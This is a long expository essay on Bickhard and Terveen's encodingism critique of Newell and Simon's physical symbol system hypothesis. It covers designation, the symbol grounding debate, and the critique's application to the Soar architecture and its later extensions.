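# Bickhard and Terveen's critique of Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis

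## Newell and Simon's account of symbols, 1976 to 1990

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis in 1976. It holds that a physical system that stores, builds and transforms structures made of symbols has what it needs for general intelligence, and that every generally intelligent system will turn out to be one. Mark Bickhard, a psychologist, and Loren Terveen, a computer scientist, replied in *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* (1995) that Newell and Simon assumed the symbols in such systems represent something and never explained how.

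Bickhard and Terveen traced the gap to an assumption they called encodingism, that all representation works like a code. One of their targets was Soar, a model of the mind's basic machinery that Newell built with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Much of the dispute is about what "symbol" means. Newell and Simon gave the word a technical meaning that implies much less than the everyday one, and Newell kept adjusting it until 1990.

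### The machine and its parts

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the printed version of their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon define a symbol as a physical pattern that can occur as a component of a larger structure. They call this larger structure an expression or symbol structure. Each occurrence of the pattern is a token, just as one letter can have many tokens on a page. The tokens in an expression are physically related in some way, such as being next to one another.

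At any moment the system holds a collection of these expressions. It also has processes that operate on expressions to produce others, and these processes can create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. The system is therefore a machine whose collection of expressions changes over time, and it exists in a world that contains other things besides symbols.

Newell and Simon added some conditions, which they had space only to mention:

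- A symbol may designate any expression whatever; nothing about its shape settles this in advance.
- For every process the machine can perform, some expression designates that process.
- The machine can create any expression and alter it in any way.
- Expressions persist until something changes or deletes them.
- The number of expressions the machine can hold is essentially unlimited.

Newell and Simon meant the physical symbol system to be a familiar kind of machine. It closely resembles a general-purpose computer, and it resembles the programming language LISP even more closely if one treats LISP as the description of a machine.

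The word "physical" meant that engineers can build these systems out of ordinary components, and that "symbol" no longer covered only the symbols people use. In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), written for the first conference on cognitive science, Newell explained that because the theory defines its own notion of symbol, it is a further hypothesis that this notion includes the symbols of human speech and thought. He considered that an open empirical question, so a critic who objects that a pattern in a computer's memory is not a symbol in the ordinary sense has not yet contradicted him.

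### The hypothesis and the evidence

Newell and Simon stated the hypothesis in one sentence: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." They meant by "necessary" that any system showing general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They meant by "sufficient" that any such system, if it is large enough, can be organised further to show general intelligence. Their standard for general intelligence was human action, meaning behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

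A single intelligent creature or machine that works without symbol structures would refute the necessity claim. The sufficiency claim is harder to test, because a program that fails may just be too small or badly organised, and the hypothesis does not specify the right organisation.

Newell and Simon nevertheless insisted that the hypothesis was empirical. They knew of no purely logical way to connect symbol systems with intelligence and allowed that the connection might not hold. They classed the hypothesis as a "law of qualitative structure", a short general statement that sets the terms on which a science works, and compared it to the cell doctrine, plate tectonics and the germ theory of disease. They noted that germ theory has many exceptions but is valuable because it directs researchers to a particular kind of cause. By 1980 Newell was comparing the physical symbol system to the theory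 of evolution, in a passage that Port reproduces for students in *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition* (1999).

The evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of working programs. Researchers picked a task that seemed to call for intelligence and wrote a program to do it, starting with puzzles, games and scheduling problems. Chess programs had progressed from merely making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. Augusto (2021) recounts in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* that the Logic Theorist of 1956 could prove most of the theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*.

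Newell and Simon drew on psychology to support the claim that a physical symbol system is necessary for intelligence. They asked people to think aloud while solving problems, then wrote programs that reproduced the recorded steps. They took many of the basic mechanisms of their General Problem Solver from such transcripts. The program worked by reducing differences between a present state and a goal. A good match between program and transcript shows that a symbol system could have produced the behaviour, but it does not show that the person is a symbol system, since other mechanisms might produce the same steps.

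Newell and Simon's last piece of evidence was the lack of a competing theory. They argued that behaviourism and Gestalt psychology had never shown that their mechanisms could account for intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, and that neither theory was nearly as specific as a program. This argument soon weakened. In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) already called it "a matter of contention" whether all cognitive architectures must be symbolic, and the same volume included a chapter on connectionism, which models thinking with networks of simple units.

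Nearly all of this evidence concerns performance. A program that finds a proof supports the hypothesis whatever one believes about how its symbols come to mean anything, or whether they do. So the evidence could be as strong as Newell and Simon thought and still not answer Bickhard and Terveen's question. Answering it requires looking at the relation Newell and Simon called designation.

### Designation, interpretation and the memory address

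In 1976, Newell and Simon wrote that an expression designates an object if a system that has the expression can use it to affect the object or can behave in ways that depend on the object. In both cases, the system gains access to the object through the expression, and they called this access "the essence of designation".

Interpretation is a special case of designation. A system interprets an expression when the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out. The system does not have to understand what the expression means. An ordinary computer interprets an instruction by fetching it from memory, decoding it and executing it.

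Newell and Simon traced the idea of designation through the history of logic and computing. Formal logic had treated proof as a game with meaningless tokens. Turing's machines mechanised the game, but the data on the tape were still only strings of zeroes and ones. The stored-program computers of the 1940s kept programs in the same memory as data, so a machine could act on descriptions stored within it. This completed the idea of interpretation. They wrote that designation, "the physical relation that underlies meaning", was still missing.

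Newell and Simon date the designating symbol to 1956 and the arrival of list processing, a programming technique they had developed with Cliff Shaw. A list could now hold the addresses of other lists. The physical model was random-access memory, in which a machine can go straight to any cell given its number. The address was a designating symbol that one could point to in the hardware. Colleagues kept asking which list finally held the data, and found it strange that there was no such list, only symbols that designated other symbol structures.

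Newell's 1980 definition, which Augusto quotes in full, is more abstract. An entity X designates an entity Y relative to a process P if P's behaviour, when P takes X as input, depends on Y. This definition drops the separate clause about affecting the object and makes the process part of the relation. The same string of bits can therefore designate a memory cell relative to a lookup routine and no cell relative to an addition routine. The definition also does not distinguish between a Y inside the machine and a Y outside it.

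### A cup on a table

Suppose cell 12 of a computer's memory contains the number 40. Cell 40 contains the token CUP and the number 73. Cell 73 contains ON and the number 58, and cell 58 contains TABLE and an end marker. Cells 40, 73 and 58 together make up the list (CUP ON TABLE), and the number in cell 12 is the address where the list starts.

Suppose the machine also has a routine that reports what the cup is on. It takes the number from cell 12, goes to cell 40, follows the chain to the third token and prints TABLE. If someone overwrites cell 58 with SHELF, the routine prints SHELF, although cell 12 has not changed. The routine's behaviour, given the 40 as input, depends on the list, so by the 1980 definition the 40 designates the list relative to that routine. The 40 also passes the 1976 test, since a program can use it to find the list and alter it. This use of a symbol to reach a structure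 stored elsewhere is symbol access, and it is a fact about the machine that an engineer can check.

The routine reaches three tokens in three cells. CUP may also be an address that leads to another list, perhaps one containing HANDLE and CERAMIC, but however far the program follows the chain, it reaches only more cells. If someone moves the real cup from the table to the shelf, no cell changes and the routine still prints TABLE, because nothing described so far makes the program's behaviour depend on any real cup.

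Such a dependence requires additional equipment. For example, a camera could feed a recognition routine that writes the list at nine o'clock because a cup is on the table, and a robot arm could use the list at noon to decide where to reach. Newell had this sort of arrangement in mind in 1980, in a passage Augusto reproduces. He argued that if a system can create an expression that depends on an entity, and a later process takes that expression as input and acts on what it records, then that process's behavior depends on the entity. He concluded that the expression designates the entity, "whether in the external world or in the memory". Newell wrote of the "great magic" by which a limited ability to access memory supports a general ability to designate.

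Access does let a machine store a record and use it hours later, in a computation nobody had planned when the record was made. But access only connects cell 12 to the list, and it would do so even without the camera, recognition routine and arm that connect the list to the cup.

Newell later came close to drawing this distinction himself. His *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), which presents Soar as a candidate for a single theory of the mind, contains a table of the parts of a symbol system. In Augusto's adaptation of that table, symbols are "patterns that provide access to distal structures". The 1989 chapter, which has almost the same list, makes clear that "distal" means elsewhere in memory, not in the physical surroundings, and that in a standard computer a symbol is a memory address.

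Newell and colleagues say that a machine needs symbols because it cannot gather in one place, ahead of time, everything a computation will need, so it must be able to fetch the rest. They add that none of the four basic functions of a symbol system (memory, symbols, operations and interpretation) is the function of representing the external world. They assign that function to "the computational system as a whole", and say that the architecture supports it but does not itself provide it. They refer the reader to Zenon Pylyshyn's chapter in the same volume for how the whole system represents the world.

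### What a false representation needs

Suppose someone moved the cup at ten. At noon the arm closes on empty air, and we would naturally call the list false. A list can be false only if some condition would make it true, in this case that the cup is on the table. The list's representational content is what it conveys about the world, which is what allows it to be true or false. In *Whither Representation?* (1998), Bickhard describes content as what specifies, for whoever understands a symbol, that it represents dogs, for example, rather than cats.

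An address is neither true nor false. The 40 stored in cell 12 may lead to the wrong cell, but that cell is wrong only because the programmer wanted a different one.

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) reply to researchers who doubted that intelligent action needs symbols at all. They describe a system in which certain patterns of sensory stimulation create a symbol, CAT, that designates the animal. They point out that this does not guarantee "that there is really a cat out there", which depends on how accurate the encoding processes are. In their view, the perceptual and motor processes supply the system's semantics by connecting its symbols with the environment.

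Suppose a fox in poor light sets off the same pattern, and the system creates CAT by mistake. If foxes at dusk regularly have this effect, the symbol depends on them as well as on cats. Calling this case an error therefore assumes that CAT is about cats alone, rather than about cats and badly lit foxes. Vera and Simon allow for the error without explaining what makes CAT about cats alone. The 1980 definition does not obviously explain this either, since it requires only that a process's behaviour depend on the thing designated.

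Bickhard's 1993 paper, *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, cites Newell's 1980 article and a 1987 paper on Soar by Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom for "naive claims" that computational systems had already captured every aspect of representation. The complaint partly fits the 1976 lecture, which presents designation as the basis of meaning. It fits the 1989 chapter less well, because Newell and colleagues deny there that symbols alone represent the outside world, though they leave Pylyshyn to explain what does.

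## The 1995 argument that designation presupposes content

Bickhard and Terveen regard encodingism as the single conceptual flaw behind the difficulties of artificial intelligence and cognitive science, one that many people had already noticed in some form. Bickhard had laid out the reasoning step by step, starting from Morse code, in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, two years before their book.

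In Morse code, three dots stand in for the letter S. The substitution is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots but not letters. Computers use bit patterns for a similar reason, because a machine can manipulate them very quickly. But the dots represent S only because the operators already know the letter and have agreed on the substitution. An encoding, in Bickhard's sense, changes the form of a representation that somebody already has and takes all its content from that representation.

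Encodingism extends this account to every representation there is. Bickhard's argument against it runs as follows:

1. An encoding represents something only by standing in for another representation, from which it borrows its content.
2. One encoding can borrow from a second, which borrows from a third, but the chain has to end. An endless chain would never reach any content to pass on.
3. The encoding at the bottom of the chain has no other representation to borrow from, or it would not be at the bottom.
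4. If all representation consists of encodings, the bottom element is an encoding too, so it must have content.
5. The only source left is the bottom element itself. But "X represents whatever X represents" gives X no content.
6. The bottom element must therefore have content and cannot have any, so representation cannot consist entirely of encodings.

Morse code avoids this problem because its chain ends with people who can read. The contradiction arises only when a theorist explains those readers' own understanding of letters and words as more code. Bickhard's *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content* treats the "empty symbol problem", the failure to give the symbols of cognitive science any content, as one of many symptoms of this contradiction.

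A chain of stand-ins cannot end with an object in the world. In Morse code, three dots can stand in for S because S is already a representation, with a role in spelling that the dots can take over. A cup is not a representation, so it has no content for the token CUP to take over. A programmer can declare that CUP represents cups, but the declaration uses the word "cup" or a thought about cups, and the token gets its content from that word or thought. Bickhard explains this through the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "X represents a cup" uses the word to talk about the object, while "X stands in for 'cup'" mentions the word itself. In both cases, X becomes a code for something the programmer already understands, and the program has no access to the relation between them.

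Bickhard also argues that encodings could not have been the first representations, because each encoding needs an earlier representation. Representation must have emerged at least once since the Big Bang, out of things that did not represent. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that nobody can learn a basic concept, so all basic concepts must be innate. Bickhard replies that innateness only moves the problem, because if learning cannot produce the first content, evolution cannot either.

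### Why a failed program would not be enough

Bickhard and Terveen criticised a research programme, a body of work that shares basic assumptions, and they held that only an argument in principle can refute one. When a program fails, its builders can always try another based on the same assumptions. According to *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, researchers had generally responded to difficulties in this way, treating each as a problem for one version of encodingism. An argument that encodings can never supply the first content also applies to programs that nobody has written yet.

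The argument is so ambitious that a single workable source of content it overlooks is enough to defeat it. The obvious place to look for such an oversight is the fifth step, which allows the bottom element no source of content but itself. Newell and Simon's notion of designation suggests two other possible sources: the structures a symbol gives access to in memory, and the outside objects on which a system's behaviour depends.

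### Following an address

Following an address, as in the (CUP ON TABLE) program, leads only to more symbols, which need content as much as the first did.

If CUP already had content, access to it through an address could still make that content available to routines throughout the program, much as Morse code makes letters available at the far end of a wire. Newell had good reason to admire this capability, but it presupposes that some symbol in the system already has content.

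### The thermostat and the frog

Dependence on outside things looks more promising, and a thermostat is about the simplest example. In the kind Bickhard describes, temperature bends a strip of two metals, and the strip switches a furnace on or off. A thermostat is much too simple to be a physical symbol system, but by Newell's 1980 definition the bend designates the temperature, because the switch acts on the bend and the bend depends on the temperature.

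The thermostat's strip bends more as the room warms, which is a factual correspondence between the two. An engineer who knows about both the strip and the room can treat one as a sign of the other and print degrees on the dial. The thermostat has access only to the strip. If someone holds a candle under the strip in a freezing room, it bends and the furnace stays off. The engineer will call this a mistake about the room, but the mechanism has done the same thing it does on a warm day.

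Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, uses the thermostat to make a parallel point about rules. One can describe it as following a rule to start the furnace when the temperature drops below 70 degrees, but no such rule appears inside it.

Bickhard uses a frog to illustrate a correspondence that only an observer knows about. Certain patterns of activity in the frog's retina or brain match patterns of light and lead the frog to flick its tongue at a fly. A scientist who concludes that the activity encodes the light has supplied the content, because the scientist knows about the light patterns and the frog does not. Bickhard calls this "observer semantics". The frog is a harder case than the thermostat, since nearly everyone supposes that frogs represent something. Bickhard supposes so too, but he denies that the correspondence explains how they do it.

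A single state also corresponds to many things at once. The strip's shape corresponds to the temperature of the strip itself, of the air beside it and, less reliably, of the room. Activity in an eye corresponds to edges and surfaces, but also to light patterns and quantum events in the retinal cells. The system's behaviour depends on all of these, so dependence alone cannot determine which one the activity represents.

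### Sensors and more powerful machines

A common answer is that sensors make the connection through transduction, which strictly means turning one form of energy into another, as a photocell turns light into a voltage. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used the idea in 1981 against James Gibson, a psychologist who held that people perceive their surroundings directly. They argued that a visual system must pick up information from light and therefore transduce "that the light is so-and-so".

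Bickhard accepts that the visual system needs internal states that vary with the light, and that such states help an animal respond properly. But he argues that a voltage can vary with the light without conveying, as a statement does, that the light is bright. Fodor and Pylyshyn had to assume that whatever varies with the light encodes it, which was the point at issue. Bickhard writes that "correspondences are cheap", since every lawful regularity in the universe provides them. For example, the height of the tide varies with the position of the moon, but the sea does not represent the moon.

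He gives the same answer about neural networks. Training can make a network's activity match categories of input without a designer having to build in the match. The network has learned a correspondence, but it has not learned that the correspondence exists or what its activity corresponds to.

Bickhard and Terveen compare finite automata with Turing machines to argue that more computing power does not help either. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them as it reads symbols one at a time. With two states, it can track whether it has read an odd or an even number of 1s. It cannot check whether all the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula, because that requires unlimited counting. A Turing machine can, because it can record the count on an unlimited tape.

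Suppose a turnstile sends the two-state automaton a 1 whenever someone walks through, so that its state corresponds to whether the number of visitors is odd or even. If an engineer connects the automaton to a coin slot instead, it runs in exactly the same way. A Turing machine has much more computational power and could keep far more elaborate records of the incoming 1s, but those records would also be the same whether the 1s came from people or coins. Bickhard and Terveen conclude that the extra power is not representational power. This matters for Newell and Simon's hypothesis because the physical symbol system closely resembles a general-purpose computer, and being able to compute anything computable can look like being able to represent anything.

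As a defender could answer, a richer machine can combine many sensors, check them against each other and so respond specifically to visitors. This makes the correspondence much more selective, but it does not explain why a selective correspondence should have content when a crude one has none.

### Vera and Simon's defence

Vera and Simon published what amounts to a defence in 1993, although they were answering advocates of situated action, not Bickhard. They argue that symbols can designate patterns of sensory stimulation and motor actions as well as other symbols. For instance, a system with the symbol CAT can also have a motor symbol that designates petting, with settings that direct the hand to the cat. They call the semantics that perception and movement supply "operational definitions", meaning that the procedures for applying a symbol and acting on it fix what it means. In their account,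 memory works as an indexed encyclopedia, in which the sight of the cat evokes the index entry that leads to stored information about cats.

So the symbols in a physical symbol system need not refer only to addresses inside the machine. Such a machine can find a cat and stroke it, and a critic who calls its symbols disconnected from the world is wrong about how it works.

The defence is weaker on content. CAT corresponds to a pattern on a sensor as well as to the animal, and "operational definitions" do not obviously make it a symbol for the animal. The recognition procedure responds to the pattern whatever produced it, as with the fox at dusk. The encyclopedia does not help, since its entries consist of more symbols. Vera and Simon admit that the link between a symbol and what it denotes can be complex and indirect, as with "China", and refer readers to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and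 Saul Kripke for a full theory.

### If designation was only ever functional

Another defence gives up the claim about meaning and holds that designation was always an engineering term for the way a process can reach or respond to something. On this view, Bickhard and Terveen read too much into the word. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird came close to this position in 1989, when they said that the whole computational system, rather than its symbols, represents the outside world.

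The argument fails against designation understood in this way. An address leads to its cell and a thermostat responds to heat, and since nobody claims that either has content, nobody has to explain how it got any. But Newell and Simon claimed more in 1976, when they presented designation as the relation that underlies meaning. Without that claim, their hypothesis describes the mechanisms of intelligence but does not explain how any of them come to be about anything.

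A defender of the hypothesis might accept this, because the hypothesis concerns intelligent action and Bickhard grants that correspondences can guide useful behaviour without content. To refute the hypothesis, and not just show that it is incomplete, Bickhard and Terveen also need the claim that some intelligent action requires content. The main candidate they offer is a system's discovery of its own errors.

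### Searle and Harnad

Two better-known arguments resemble this one. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, answering Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of the characters. His replies would pass for a native speaker's, yet he would understand no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules would not understand it either. He used a judgement about one imagined case to argue against the idea that running the right program is enough for a mind. Bickhard and Terveen argue from what it takes for something to be a code, so their argument also applies to theories that don't involve computer programs, such as the view that nerve cells encode light.

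Harnad's view is closer to Bickhard and Terveen's. He illustrates what he calls the symbol grounding problem by asking how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown characters. He thinks the suggestion to simply attach a symbol system to cameras and other devices badly underestimates how hard it is to pick out the things symbols refer to.

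Harnad's solution nevertheless starts from the senses. A system would form "iconic representations", internal analogues of the shapes that objects such as horses cast on the retina, and use them to judge how alike two horses look. These representations are not selective enough to identify a horse, so the system would also have feature detectors, some innate and some learned, that pick out what distinguishes horses from things that might be confused with them. The name "horse" would attach to the detectors' output, and the system could then form other symbols by combining grounded names into descriptions.

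Bickhard rejects Harnad's proposal in a few lines, writing that whether a correspondence is digital or analogue has no bearing on whether the system knows that it exists or what it is with. This is a brief reply to a proposal that relies heavily on learned detectors, though his reply about trained networks covers those as well. Harnad offers a mechanism for sorting horses from non-horses, and Bickhard objects that sorting horses falls short of representing them as horses.

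### Must a system know what its symbols correspond to?

By this point Bickhard has given nearly the same answer to every proposal. He argues that a correspondence is a representation for a system only if the system knows what the correspondence is with, and that to know this, the system must already have the content the correspondence was supposed to provide. For instance, a system that knows "canine" corresponds to dogs can already represent dogs.

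The dilemma works only if content requires such knowledge. Bickhard includes this requirement in his definition of content as "the system's knowledge of what (a) representation is supposed to represent". Many philosophers would reject the requirement. Putnam, to whom Vera and Simon refer their readers, pointed out that he could not tell an elm from a beech but still meant elms when he said "elm". Kripke argued that a name can pass from speaker to speaker and keep referring to the same person, even if the latest speaker has most of the facts wrong.

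These examples show that an individual speaker doesn't need the knowledge, but they are less useful for explaining how content begins. Putnam's speaker relies on other people who can tell the trees apart, and Kripke's chain typically starts with someone who picks out a person and names them. In both cases somebody already represents the thing, so a critic can still ask where the first content came from.

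Fodor's theory is a better test, because it tries to explain what gives a symbol content without assuming that anyone knows anything. Suppose cows cause a certain symbol, and horses on dark nights sometimes cause it too. Fodor holds that the symbol means cow because the horses' effect depends on the cows' effect and not the reverse. If cows did not cause the symbol, horses would not either. Bickhard's counterexample is a poison molecule that triggers a cell by mimicking the control molecule that normally fits the cell's receptor. The poison's effect depends on the control molecule's in the same one-sided way, but nobody thinks the receptor represents anything. Fodor could restrict his rule to states that are already representations, but then he would need to explain what made them so. Fodor conceded in 1987 that "we haven't got a ghost of a Naturalistic theory" of how situations come to encode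 information.

Other theorists appeal to evolution. The frog's neural response exists because it helped earlier frogs catch flies, and on this view that history makes it a representation of flies. Bickhard replies that an observer can learn from the history which correspondence was useful, but the frog can learn nothing from it. This reply depends on the disputed premise that content must be available to the system that has it. The history is a fact whether or not any observer knows it, and the theory does not require the frog to know it. Bickhard needs an independent reason for the premise, and his own theory must satisfy it without the same regress.

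Without the premise, the contradiction no longer follows, because some relation between a symbol and the world could give content to the bottom of the chain. The argument then does not prove that no encoding theory could work. It still counts against designation as Newell defined it, because a relation that holds between a metal strip and the weather cannot by itself make a symbol mean something.

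## The critique of Soar, and Soar since

In *SOAR*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) presented Soar as an early version of a system that would handle the full range of tasks and learn about every aspect of them. Soar learned from every task it performed, and a system that learns might acquire content its designers never supplied. Bickhard and Terveen argued that Soar's learning saved effort but created no new representations.

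### A tie between three moves

Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, which consists of states and operators that turn one state into another. The search ends when Soar reaches a state that satisfies the goal. Newell's problem space hypothesis, proposed in 1980, holds that all goal-directed symbolic activity takes this form. This includes routine activity, where the system already has the knowledge to choose the right operator at every step.

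The main example in the 1987 paper is the eight puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three board with one gap:

```
Start      Goal
2 8 3      1 2 3
1 6 4      8 _ 4
7 _ 5      7 6 5
```

A state is an arrangement of the tiles, and an operator slides a neighbouring tile into the gap. From the starting state, Soar can move the 6 down, the 5 left or the 7 right.

Soar's long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules. Its working memory describes the current situation, and every rule that matches this description fires at the same time. Some rules add preferences, for instance that a move is acceptable or that one move is better than another. A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to pick an operator. If the rules propose three moves and nothing ranks them, the procedure cannot pick one, and Soar reaches an impasse.

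Soar responds by creating a subgoal to break the tie. It works on the subgoal in a second problem space, whose operators evaluate the competing moves. If no rule supplies a value for a move, Soar reaches another impasse and creates a further subgoal, in which it tries the move internally. Moving the 6 down scores 1 because it puts that tile where the goal requires it. Moving the 5 or the 7 scores −1 because it takes a tile out of its proper place. These scores produce a preference for moving the 6, so Soar drops the subgoals and makes the move. Newell and his co-authors called this universal subgoaling, because Soar can treat any decision it cannot make directly as a separate problem to solve.

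### What the stored rule leaves out

Soar then stores what it found as a new rule, a process called chunking. It records the rules that fired during a subgoal and the facts they matched. Working backwards from the result, it picks out the facts that contributed to it and existed before the subgoal did. Those facts become the conditions of the new rule, and the result becomes its action. In the example, the new rule in effect gives a move a score of 1 if it would slide a tile into the gap and the gap is where that tile belongs.

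The rule does not mention the number 6 because Soar never checked the tile's number while evaluating the move. It checked that the tile was the one the goal puts in that cell. Soar also replaces identifiers, its internal names for particular tiles and cells, with variables. Newell and colleagues explain that an identifier points to an object but "carries no meaning of its own". The rule therefore applies to any tile that is about to land in its proper place.

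Soar examined 20 states to solve one puzzle without chunking, 15 with chunking, and 10 when it solved the same puzzle again. After practicing on a puzzle with a different start and goal, it examined 16 states to solve the first puzzle instead of 20, so the rules it had learned transferred.

The researchers also tested Soar on part of the work done by R1, a program that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. One job took Soar 1,731 decision cycles, or rounds of choosing what to do next. Adding ten handwritten rules about which options to prefer cut this to 150. With chunking instead of those rules, the job took 485 cycles the first time and 7 when Soar repeated it.

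The 1987 paper reported no sign yet of where chunking would reach its limits as a general learning mechanism. *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) described all of Soar's learning as chunking and reported new results on acquiring facts.

### Who described the puzzle

Bickhard and Terveen objected that programmers, rather than Soar, encode the task. The eight puzzle supports their objection. Before Soar could make a move, researchers had to write rules defining the starting position, the goal and the legal moves. They also had to decide how to describe a board. They gave each tile and cell its own symbol and used separate "bindings" to record which tile was in which cell, so a move changed only the bindings.

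Newell and colleagues acknowledge that such choices affect how well Soar generalises. It generalises best when the description keeps independent aspects of a situation separate. Chunking could leave the tile's number out of the general rule because a researcher had already separated the tile from its number and its location. That researcher therefore deserves part of the credit for the rule.

The stored rule also uses only the researchers' terms, such as "tile", "cell" and "binding". A handwritten rule already checked, after a move, whether a tile had landed where it belongs. Chunking produced a rule that can recognise such a move beforehand. The new rule is useful because it saves Soar the trial move, but it adds no term to the language. Replacing an identifier with a variable or leaving out an unused condition doesn't add one either, though both make a statement more general.

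Soar's designers conceded much of this. They listed the automatic acquisition of new tasks and the creation of new representations among Soar's major missing features, and they expected to add most of what was missing without major changes. Bickhard and Terveen's argument about where content comes from implies that adding more mechanisms of the same kind would not be enough.

### Recursion and "reflection"

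Many of Soar's subgoals concern its own decisions, such as which operator to choose. The 1987 paper concluded that Soar can "reflect" on its own problem solving to any number of levels. Bickhard and Terveen replied that subgoaling is recursive control, in which one process pauses while another runs, then continues with the result. Words such as "reflection" and "introspection" suggest that the system also has thoughts about its own thinking.

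Soar keeps more information than it would need just to pause and restart. When it reaches a tie, it records the kind of impasse, the competing operators and the goal they were meant to serve, and its rules can use all of this. But whether these records are about Soar's reasoning, in the way that a person's thoughts can be about their own reasoning, is the same question as whether the token CUP is about cups.

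Soar's developers wrote in 1988 that its recursion concerns control, not "aboutness". This largely settles the point in Bickhard and Terveen's favour, although it also suggests that the developers meant less by "reflect" than the word implies. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), Laird gave Soar a "no" for self-awareness because its agents have no explicit representation of a self. He rated its ability to reason about its own reasoning "partial" because the built-in mechanism is used mainly to decide how to act.

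### Learning within a fixed space

Bickhard and Terveen also argued more broadly that a system that selects from possibilities fixed in advance, using a standard of error fixed in advance, presupposes the knowledge that a theory of learning should explain. In the eight puzzle, the Soar researchers fixed the possibilities when they chose the terms for describing boards and moves. They fixed the standard when they decided to score a move by whether it put a tile in its proper place.

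That standard is imperfect, because a player sometimes has to move a tile out of place to solve the puzzle. With practice, Soar applies the standard faster, but Newell and colleagues acknowledge that chunking does not correct it here and that the stored rules have the same flaws.

This also creates a difficulty for the problem space hypothesis. Someone who meets a new kind of problem has to find a useful way to think about it. If all goal-directed thinking is search through a problem space, finding a new space must itself be a search through some other space. In Soar, a subgoal can produce a problem space, but Soar must pursue that subgoal in a space too. The hypothesis does not explain what supplies the first space.

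Taken literally, though, the claim about learning is too strong. The rules of chess determine every possible game, but a person who knows the rules still has to learn which openings are good, even though the possible moves and the definition of winning never change. Bickhard and Terveen's point is more convincing about the terms and standards, which a learner of this kind can use but cannot create. How much this matters depends on how often intelligent learning requires new terms or standards.

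### What Soar has gained

Soar has gained several features since the 1980s, including reinforcement learning, which adjusts numerical preferences for operators according to the rewards that follow. A robot can use this to learn when to turn and when to drive forward as it approaches an object. Rules in the agent still determine what counts as a reward, though they can draw on signals from outside. Laird reports that standard Soar has no built-in rewards, although an experimental version derived them from a theory of emotion. Soar can therefore learn which actions satisfy a standard, but its designers usually still set that standard.

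Soar also has a memory for facts and another for past experiences. Its spatial and visual system stores images or three-dimensional scenes, which an agent can use to imagine a vehicle's path and check for collisions. Filters turn parts of a scene into symbols, which can represent, for example, that an object is a box or is to the left of another object. An agent can keep track of a block even when a robot's arm hides it from the robot's camera.

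Researchers have built Soar agents for more than 20 real-world robots, so Soar today does more than manipulate symbols about puzzles. The 1987 paper listed interaction with an external environment among Soar's missing features, and Soar now has it. However, a filter's output depends on a scene much as a thermostat's metal strip depends on temperature, so Bickhard and Terveen's objection to treating dependence as content still applies. Soar also has no built-in way to learn new perceptual categories.

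Rosie, a Soar agent that learns from instructions in restricted English, is the best reply to the charge that programmers encode the task. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including their goals, legal moves and special terms such as "captured". A teacher explains each game and Rosie builds its own description of it, so nobody has to program each game separately.

But Rosie starts with a good deal of knowledge about language and tasks, and Laird writes that without close human guidance it "is unable to get very far on its own". It cannot learn new abstract concepts or operators independently. After 40 years of work on Soar, Laird finds that it most lacks the ability to develop from the architecture and some innate knowledge into a broadly capable agent. This is close to Bickhard and Terveen's complaint, although he treats it as a gap for further research to fill and they trace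 it to a mistaken theory of representation.

The charge about fixed standards of error is harder to apply to IMPROV, which Doug Pearson built in Soar in 1995. IMPROV detects conflicts between its knowledge about its actions and what it observes, and then corrects that knowledge. Observations of the world, and not just a programmer's scoring rule, can therefore reveal its errors, although its designers still supplied the method for detecting such conflicts.

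More recent work uses language models for part of the encoding. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to turn natural language into Soar rules. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) puts a Soar agent at the centre of a robot system and uses a language model to translate between people's words and the agent's symbols. Programmers no longer have to write every rule or translate every instruction, but the translation still comes from outside Soar.

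Soar's ability to write rules is less radical than it can sound. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes Soar as "effectively updating its source code" when it adds a rule to its memory. The description is fair, but a program can add to its own code indefinitely without changing the language the code is written in.

### Rosenbloom's revised hypothesis

Rosenbloom, one of Soar's creators, has since proposed replacing the physical symbol system hypothesis, mainly in response to the success of neural networks and probabilistic methods (*Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, 2023). A symbol system can in principle do any calculation these methods do, but Rosenbloom argues that the achievements of purely symbolic programs no longer show that symbols alone are enough for intelligence. And if a mind needs its statistical processing to run as fast as its symbolic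 processing, it cannot build the statistics out of many symbolic steps, because that would be too slow.

His replacement hypothesis is that hybrid symbol systems, which attach numbers to symbols, are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. He also reduces a symbol to an "atom", which is distinct from other symbols and has no smaller symbols as parts. It need not designate anything. By this definition the nodes of a neural network are symbols with numbers attached, so the success of neural networks becomes evidence for the hypothesis. But the claim of necessity becomes much harder to refute, because so many systems now count as symbol systems.

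Making designation optional answers the objection that some symbols in a working system represent nothing, but it does not explain how the other symbols represent something. Rosenbloom accepts that a system seems to need designation somewhere. He mentions the objection that symbols lack a connection to the world only to summarise the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's reply that the original hypothesis already included that connection.

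Rosenbloom's own example, a small network that takes one word as input and produces another, shows why the question remains. The numbers at the network's input designate the word "Allen", which designates Allen Newell. But a process outside the network converts words into numbers, and Rosenbloom notes that the word itself plays no part in the network's processing. The network would run the same way if those numbers had been assigned to a different name.

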